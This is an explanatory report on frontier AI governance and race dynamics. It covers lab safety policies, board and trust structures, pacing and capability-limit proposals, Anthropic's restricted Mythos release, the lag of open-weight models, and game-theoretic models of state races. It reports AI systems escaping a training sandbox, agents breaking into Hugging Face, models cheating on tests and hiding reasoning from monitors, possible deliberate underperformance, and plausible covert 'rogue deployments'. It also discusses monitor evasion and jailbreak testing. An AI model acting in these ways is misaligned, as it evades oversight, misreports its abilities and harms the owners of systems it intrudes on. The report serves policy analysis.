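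Five days later, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The statement appeared in an amended S-1, the filing a company makes with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic said it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company must pursue ambitious security research, log all its important AI development work, and have AI search the logs for trouble. It must also assess its models' alignment and publish the results. If it heavily redacts a risk report, an outside reviewer must see the full version.

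Anthropic has promised to delay in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which is when models of AI races predict the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in other cases.

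Under the old policy, Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so could require expensive protections or a pause. The November statement is some evidence that companies are more honest when the consequences are milder. But Anthropic may also have had other reasons to be honest, since METR had just published its findings and a company about to sell shares takes a legal risk if it leaves out something important.

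### Who can overrule the managers?

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations. Under Delaware law, the directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit named in its charter and the interests of people its conduct affects. This protects directors who turn down profit for safety, but does little to force them to. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so the owner of a hacked server could not.

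Anthropic's Trust is stronger on paper. The company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and gain the right to choose a growing share of its directors, up to a majority. They have less power over the safety policy itself. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic needs the Trust's explicit approval when it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its models add little to the risk that rivals already create. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent.

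At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints and can replace the commercial company's directors. When the company reorganised in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the foundation's safety committee could halt the release of a model. The foundation also received about a quarter of the company's shares, so most of its wealth depends on OpenAI's success. The two boards initially had almost the same members.

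| Arrangement | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety policy | Anthropic's managers and board | The board, after consulting the Trust |
| Public benefit status | Shareholders with a large enough stake | Shareholders, by majority vote |
| Anthropic's Trust | The trustees, through the directors they choose | A large supermajority of shareholders |
| OpenAI's foundation | The foundation's board and two attorneys general | The foundation, within its agreements with the attorneys general |

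California law requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But Anthropic covers its legal duties in a document separate from its voluntary policy, so breaking the policy would not necessarily break the law.

Formal power can also fail when someone uses it. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Although the dispute was not openly about safety, it showed that a board without a financial stake could not hold out against staff and investors who had one. Trustees or a safety committee that halted a valuable model could face the same revolt.

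### What stock-market investors change

By September 2026 both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, according to Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the market's reaction to discourage restraint even if executives sincerely want to slow down. AI stocks fell in the week after several company heads called for a slowdown. But Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing.

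Listing on a stock exchange also makes false claims about containment more expensive, because public shareholders who lose money when a company misleads them can sue. But a company can avoid that risk by promising less. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public but "not hard commitments", and its lawyers will have no reason to want firmer wording once it has public shareholders.

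Large index funds hold shares in many companies and would lose money from an accident at any of them, so in principle they should care more than a single developer does about the part of the risk that falls on others. But about 40% of the stock market is tied to AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, so a slowdown would cost these funds money immediately.

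### Employees as a check

Staff often know about weak containment long before regulators or shareholders do, and they have influence because they are hard to replace. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always took more interest in the practice afterward. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

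Anthropic lets employees report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and lets them report to a board member if the complaint concerns the officer in charge of the policy. A California law, SB 53, also protects staff responsible for critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it. It does not cover reports to journalists or private evaluators.

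An employee whose objections fail inside the company can resign publicly. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone, but he stayed because he believed the company was trying its best. Martin counts these statements among the reasons AI risk suddenly attracted so much public attention. However, an employee can use a resignation as a protest only once, and it leaves the company with one fewer person inclined to object.

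On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says that an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and it says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he says talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

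The two accounts may describe the same conduct, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something important. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's response was fair without knowing what the researchers passed on. Either way, colleagues may become more cautious. A written agreement on what staff may tell evaluators, like the one METR has with Anthropic, would leave less room for such disputes. Amodei now wants the law to require companies to host evaluators who have the same access as employees.

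### Rivals who ask to be slowed down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Altman told reporters that OpenAI helped shape the wording.

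The statement does not bind its signatories, and it asks only for the ability to slow down later. It may still be useful because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies within a certain range of risks will either all race or all pace, depending on what each expects the others to do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary.

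The heads of the companies went further in September. Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to pace frontier AI development, and within 24 hours leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Earlier that week, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had rejected a pause, arguing that China would not join.

OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. A sacrifice like that is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, because a company that only wanted to look responsible would have chosen something that set it back less. But the pause followed an accident, so it doesn't show that OpenAI would stop before one.

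### A limit on capability

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, which would tie it directly to containment. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limit.

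OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. It shows how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower scores are better. At each step, the model assigns some probability p to the token (roughly, a word or part of one) that actually comes next. Its loss is the average of −ln p, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens.

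Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own scores to start the process. He acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Four days after OpenAI's proposal, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's scores too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three problems with basing a limit on loss.

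The main problem with a limit on loss is that developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned from text but has not yet been through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

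Kaplan also argues that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable, and so avoid the limit with almost no drawback. A limit on pretraining alone would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's flawed training environments, which may have contributed to the break-ins, were used for reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds a concern from Anthropic's post, that laboratories held at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train.

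The companies don't yet have a common scale for loss either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. An auditor could fix this by testing every model on the same secret texts.

Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are more directly related to the danger. But a developer could also make a finished model underperform on a test, and Anthropic's repeated revisions of its research threshold show how hard it is to define acceleration. The ability to evade monitoring matters most for containment, because a limit based on it would tighten when the model became harder to supervise. Pachocki had also suggested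 combining loss with other measurements, so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange might suggest.

### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to delay their products may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are particularly suspicious of agreements between rivals to limit output. A good motive is not enough to make such an agreement legal, and in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe structures. Courts have good reason to be wary, since companies can also agree to delay safety improvements. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a government case that accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls.

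The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A containment agreement, such as a promise to keep test machines offline or to share reports of break-ins, restricts nobody's sales and would be much easier to defend than a pacing agreement, such as a promise to release no better model before spring. Under Pachocki's version of the limits, each laboratory would adopt them individually, which is legally safer than a contract between competitors but gives no laboratory a way to enforce the limits against the others. Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by setting the limits itself or by exempting a supervised agreement. The White House accord brings the companies together to develop common standards, but a voluntary accord cannot change antitrust law.

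### Making the prize smaller

A windfall clause, the pledge to give away a large share of any extraordinary profits, lowers enmity (how much each team minds losing) in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Bova and colleagues work out by how much. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and d measures how far a company dislikes seeing money go to good causes rather than to itself (0 for not at all, 1 if the donations are worthless to it), enmity shrinks by the factor

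(1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

The effect is clearest in the earlier case of two teams that have maximum enmity and know nothing about anyone's capability. They had a 50% chance of disaster when μ = 1.

| Share of the prize pledged | What a donated dollar is worth to the company | Effective enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 50% |
| Half | 80 cents | 0.56 | 10% |
| Half | 20 cents | 0.83 | 40% |
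| Half | Nothing | 1 | 50% |
| Nine-tenths | 20 cents | 0.36 | 0% |

In the second row, each company's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.58 of the full prize, counting the value it places on the donations, because it is much less likely to lose everything in a disaster. Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by joining for this reason, especially when the race is dangerous. The clause could be written to take effect only if every competitor joined, so that no company could benefit from the safer race without signing.

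The weakness, shown in the fourth row, is that a company that cares nothing for the causes it would support competes just as recklessly for the half it keeps. Investors probably care little about those causes, since they buy shares to make money for themselves. Bova and colleagues also recognise that the winner of such a race might become powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to collect.

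OpenAI had a similar arrangement from 2019, which capped its investors' returns, at 100 times the investment for the earliest, and promised the nonprofit anything above the cap. Its 2025 reorganisation replaced the capped returns with ordinary shares. OpenAI gave up the cap when it needed more capital and the windfall had begun to look possible, so a windfall clause would need an enforcer that investors could not persuade to change the clause.

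### How well have voluntary promises worked?

In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. On securing model weights, the commitment closest to containment, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. A zero may mean that a company keeps its security arrangements secret, which can be sensible. The scores therefore measure whether outsiders can check the promises more than whether the companies kept them, but a company still risks little by breaking a promise that nobody can check.

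The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The Canadian chemical producers' association created a programme called Responsible Care the following year, and its American counterpart adopted it in 1988. Members of the American association had to adopt the programme's codes on pollution and safety, but the association did not require outside inspections and had no serious penalty for members who fell short.

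King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government data on toxic releases to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and after the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies will join for the reputation and leave the work to others.

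Later research on accidents was more encouraging. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. Voluntary codes may work better where a company already has a private reason to be careful. If so, AI companies would be more likely to keep promises to guard their weights, which are very valuable to them, than promises to keep their agents out of other people's computers.

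### Does restraint protect the leaders?

Critics suspect that AI companies warn about danger to hold back competitors. Saanya Ojha, in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, describes this suspicion as the familiar response whenever Amodei writes about risk, and rejects it because the essays seem intellectually honest. But outsiders can't easily judge sincerity, and a sincere proposal can still entrench the company that makes it. It is more useful to ask whom each kind of restraint would hurt.

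Audits and licences burden small companies most, while a cap on capability stops the leader first and gives the others time to catch up. A leader that asks for a cap is therefore giving up an advantage, unless it expects to lose its lead anyway. Either kind of rule could hurt customers, because companies have less need to compete on price when they release better models less often.

AI stocks fell after the September calls, which suggests that investors did not expect a cartel, but this is weak evidence because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed at the time. Lobbying may be better evidence. Amodei opposes a broad ban on state AI laws and says that complying with regulation should not shield a company from lawsuits, which are odd positions for someone seeking protection. OpenAI's record is less consistent. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accuses it of working to weaken or defeat bills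 in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. Without some kind of outside audit, nobody could tell whether a company was respecting the limits OpenAI now proposes.

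## How long can a developer keep a model from release while rivals advance?

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but gave access only to selected organisations that build or protect important software. Nine weeks later it offered a model of similar ability to everyone. This is the best recent example of a leading developer holding back a product in a close race.

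### Who got Mythos Preview

Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. In *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to give them up to $100 million in credits for using the model and to donate $4 million to open-source security organisations.

Anthropic said it restricted the model because the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Attackers could use the same ability, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, published on the day of the announcement, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) called the restriction necessary.

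Anthropic hoped to offer this level of ability to all its users once its safeguards were strong enough, but it set no date. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card (its report on a model's abilities and risks) without selling the model. By June 2 Anthropic was expanding the project to around 200 organisations, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

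On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Anyone could buy access to Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request. If a request involves hacking, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers it instead. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the classifiers for hacking, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first.

Anthropic reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and found none. The UK's AISI, however, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic went ahead because it thinks no developer can rule out such jailbreaks, and it aims to make them so slow and difficult to carry out that it can catch them. That standard is sensible, but Anthropic alone judged whether it had met it, and each week of delay gave it more reason to conclude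 that it had.

### Caution, publicity or a shortage of chips?

Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much revenue the delay cost. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate revenue rises by almost half in nine weeks, so Anthropic could afford to wait, though an earlier release might have brought in more. Anthropic also kept its lead. *Behold Mythos!* records that Fable 5 debuted at the top of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. Its lead made it easier to take precautions, as in the race models.

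Anthropic gained publicity and closer ties with some of the world's largest technology buyers. It also attracted the government's attention, which was predictable because it had described its own model as a danger to national infrastructure. Leicht writes in *Locked Down* that the administration stopped Anthropic from expanding Glasswing further, and that officials accepted Fable 5 only after long negotiations. The export controls of June 12 then took both new models off the market for nearly three weeks. Other developers may decide to describe their models more modestly.

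Sceptics suspected that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for publicity, or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Some evidence supports the second suspicion. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, and Fable 5 cost less than half as much. Even so, Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company would restore it once supply caught up with demand. Anthropic therefore probably couldn't have served Mythos Preview to all its customers in April.

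A shortage of chips does not explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everybody but restricted Mythos 5 to approved organisations, since the two are the same underlying model at the same price. A company that was only short of chips could have raised its prices and sold to whoever would pay.

The danger was more than marketing. AISI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an attack on the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company.

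Anthropic's explanation therefore fits the pattern of access best, though a shortage of computing power may have made the delay easier to accept. Caution, publicity and the shortage all favoured a restricted release, so the case is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do if caution meant giving up sales it could easily make.

### How soon others catch up

A developer that withholds a model has to watch two groups of competitors. One group is other companies with closed models, which can take its customers and were close behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Mythos Preview a score of 165 on the research group Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored 162.

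Open-weight models matter more for safety because nobody can recall them and users can remove their safeguards. The lag between the best closed and open models therefore limits how long a closed developer's precautions can keep an ability from becoming widely available.

Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's overall score. Epoch AI compares scores on its cybersecurity index in a similar way. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three new cyber ranges.

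| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Overall, December 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 days |
| Overall, best American open model, December 3 | Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days |
| Cybersecurity index, October | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6–7 months |
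| Cyber ranges, counted to November 4 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The lag in the first two rows grew by 29 days over 29 days because no better open model had appeared. It shrinks suddenly when one does, so a single figure can be misleading. Raschka also leaves out private models, so a developer that had finished a model months before selling it would have a longer actual lead than these figures show.

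Several other estimates are in the same range. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, and the lag was broadly unchanged by December. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Mozilla favours open software, which may bias its estimate, but Epoch AI's average is also about four months.

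Results from single tests need more caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws. It trailed both at turning flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai ran the comparison itself. On Epoch AI's broader index, GLM-5.3 was still slightly below Mythos Preview two months later. Z.ai also limited early access to selected security partners, so it, like American developers, sees a reason to stage a release.

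Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The nine-week restriction's effect on that date is less clear. If Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, did all its own research, it would have reached this level in November whether Anthropic released its model in April or June. Withholding the model would then have given defenders nine weeks of exclusive use without delaying the open model. If open developers instead learn from the products they can buy, a later release also delays them.

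Open models add to the commercial pressure. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. A developer that keeps its best model off the market has to sell an older one, which cheap open models may already match.

### Theft and distillation

A thief who copies the weights gets the model's capabilities without waiting for open models to catch up. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and the classifiers that make Fable 5 fit for general use run as separate systems, so someone who stole only the weights would get the unrestricted version.

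A competitor can copy a model through distillation, without breaking into the developer's systems. It sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The copy is usually imperfect, but it saves the competitor research and may lack the original's safeguards. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries. Fable 5's classifiers screen for such attempts and pass suspicious requests to the weaker model.

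Withholding a model prevents most distillation, because only approved organisations can query it. Selling it to everyone gives would-be copiers the same access as genuine customers. Leicht describes developers' assurances about distillation as "probabilistic and time-limited", because they can usually promise only that copying a model undetected would take a while.

How much a developer gains from paying for security depends on who is likely to steal the model. In a hypothetical example, a developer's six-month lead is worth $1 billion a month, and a commercial rival would end it by stealing the weights. Security that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20% to 5% is then worth $0.9 billion a year to the developer. If the likely thief is instead a foreign intelligence service that would use the model for espionage and not sell it, the developer would lose few customers, and the same security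 might not pay for itself. The harm to other people could be much greater. This may be one reason Anthropic now recommends security against hostile states for the whole industry and no longer promises it itself.

Security also takes time from research. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. Anthropic also now keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to help catch attacks, a policy that some businesses with confidential data will dislike.

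### Keeping the best model inside

A developer could avoid jailbreaks and distillation by never selling its most capable model. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies are debating whether to do this. More than two dozen sources told Axios that the companies have models much more powerful than those on sale, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe their employers can release them safely. Some want to deploy future frontier models only internally, while others want to stop training new ones.

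The sources are anonymous, and their number does not show how common these views are. But the reasons they give are consistent with the events of the summer. They say that models cheat on their tests and sometimes hide their reasoning from monitors.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models. One of the models behind the agents that broke into Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, which supports Anthropic's point.

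Internal models sometimes have weaker safeguards than public ones. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Gioino (2026) adds in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Chan called missing safeguards a possible factor in some recent incidents but did not name one. The clearest examples of weaker safeguards come from hacking tests, in which the companies had reasons to remove filters. Everyday internal use may be better protected, since OpenAI's monitors covered most of its internal coding agents.

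Everyday use inside the company is still a concern while a model is kept from release. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside such companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge. An internal model can also have unusual access to the company's code, computers and future models. Withholding it from customers limits how many people can misuse it but doesn't limit that access.

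### The model that is worth more unsold

A developer may have a commercial reason to keep a model to itself. If the model speeds up AI research, it helps the developer build the next one sooner. Rivals can't use it for their own research or distil it, and the developer can use all the available chips for its own experiments. For example, if a developer and its rival start level and a private model doubles the developer's pace, the developer will have a six-month lead after six months. The developer still has to pay for its chips, but selling older models may cover the cost.

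METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how large this effect already is. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

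Lorica (2026) describes the estimate's limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so research that depends on judgement may have sped up less. METR also did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

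Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its broad conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The report left out most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to judge how long the acceleration could last.

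Anthropic's fear of helping rivals is reasonable, but it also lets the company withhold the best evidence about a danger on the grounds that the evidence is valuable. The public version of its August risk report said the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says the models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

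Outsiders who see only released models can miss that progress is accelerating. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are consistent with steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. If developers release less, governments and rivals will have less warning of what those developers have built.

### What defenders did with the time

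Delaying a release is useful if defenders use the time, as Glasswing's partners did. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* reports that by May 22 Mythos Preview had identified more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But finding a flaw protects nobody until a programmer has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

The interval between the publication of a security fix and its installation has become more dangerous. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the original flaw. Lee (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. For software that people update slowly, a head start in finding flaws could even help attackers, unless users install the fixes before a capable open model is released.

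In October, so many critical vulnerabilities became public at once that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that emergency security teams were under strain, but takes the influx of people and money into repairs as a sign that the system was working. The disclosures came about six months after Mythos Preview, roughly when trouble would be expected given how far open-weight models lag. The timing doesn't prove that open models caused the surge, because defenders using AI were also finding more flaws.

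Each head start also covers only one generation of models. By December, two OpenAI models had solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which has stronger defences than the one Mythos Preview completed in April. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking for the test, but users could remove any safeguards from an open model with the same ability. If open models stay as far behind as they have been recently, defenders have until about the middle of 2027 to prepare for one. More money would help the people who write and distribute fixes use that time. In April, Anthropic offered up to 25 times as much in credits for its own model as it donated to open-source security organisations.

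## What would make states want containment?

A government that holds back its AI developers may let a rival gain a lead and turn that lead into military and economic power. If it lets them race, they may lose control of a system they built in a hurry, and the worst accidents would also harm other countries. It also has to guess what the rival is doing, because no court or regulator has authority over both.

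In an invented example, two states each choose whether to race or to accept limits on how powerful their AI systems become and rules for containing them. If only one races, it gains 10 points from its lead and the other loses 30, since a government may fear a dominant rival more than it values dominance. Each state that races also adds some chance of a catastrophe in which both would lose 100 points.

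| Chance of catastrophe that each racing state adds | Best choice if the rival accepts limits | Best choice if the rival races | How sure a state must be of its rival before restraint pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Race | Race | Restraint never pays |
| 15% | Accept limits | Race | More than 75% |
| 20% | Accept limits | Race | More than 50% |
| 25% | Accept limits | Race | More than 25% |
| 35% | Accept limits | Accept limits | Restraint always pays |

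At 5%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both lose 10 points if they both race and nothing if they both accept limits. Between 10% and 30%, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if the other is restrained. At 20%, for instance, a state that breaks the limits alone expects to lose 10 points, so it has no reason to cheat. But if its rival races, it loses 50 points by holding back and 40 by racing.

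A treaty between states in a prisoner's dilemma has to punish cheating heavily enough to change what each state wants, whereas in an assurance game it only has to convince each state that the other is complying. Evidence that AI is dangerous can partly replace inspections, because a government that sees more danger needs less certainty that its rival is complying. But both governments have to believe the evidence. A government that puts the added danger at 5% will race, and a rival that expects this will race too, even if it puts the danger at 20%.

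Assurance is enough within some range only because falling behind hurts a state more than leading helps it. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins", quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, implies a prize large enough to eliminate that range. Vice President JD Vance has sounded more like a player in an assurance game. In an exchange quoted in AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, an interviewer asked him whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable. Vance said he did not know, because if it paused, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" Inspections could show whether China had paused, but they would do little to change Trump's mind.

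### What rivals know about each other

Albert Einstein said after the Second World War that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses this case to introduce a model of how uncertainty about a rival's success affects the risks states take.

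They start from the race of Armstrong and colleagues, in which each competitor's score is its capability minus its safety level, and add luck. The state with the higher score no longer wins for certain. If it is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. When m is low, a weaker state may stumble on the discovery first. When m is high, even a small lead nearly always wins.

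For two states with maximum enmity, capabilities between 0 and 1, and no knowledge of anyone's capability, including their own, the model's formula gives these results:

| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a state 0.5 ahead wins | Safety level each state chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 82% | 0.88 | 12% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.69 | 31% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.58 | 42% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |

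Luck makes the race safer because a state gains less by cutting its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness usually raises the risk when luck plays no part. When luck matters enough, openness does more good than harm because it calms states that learn they are far apart in capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting all states know each other's capability is safer than letting each know only its own, except when the race is highly decisive.

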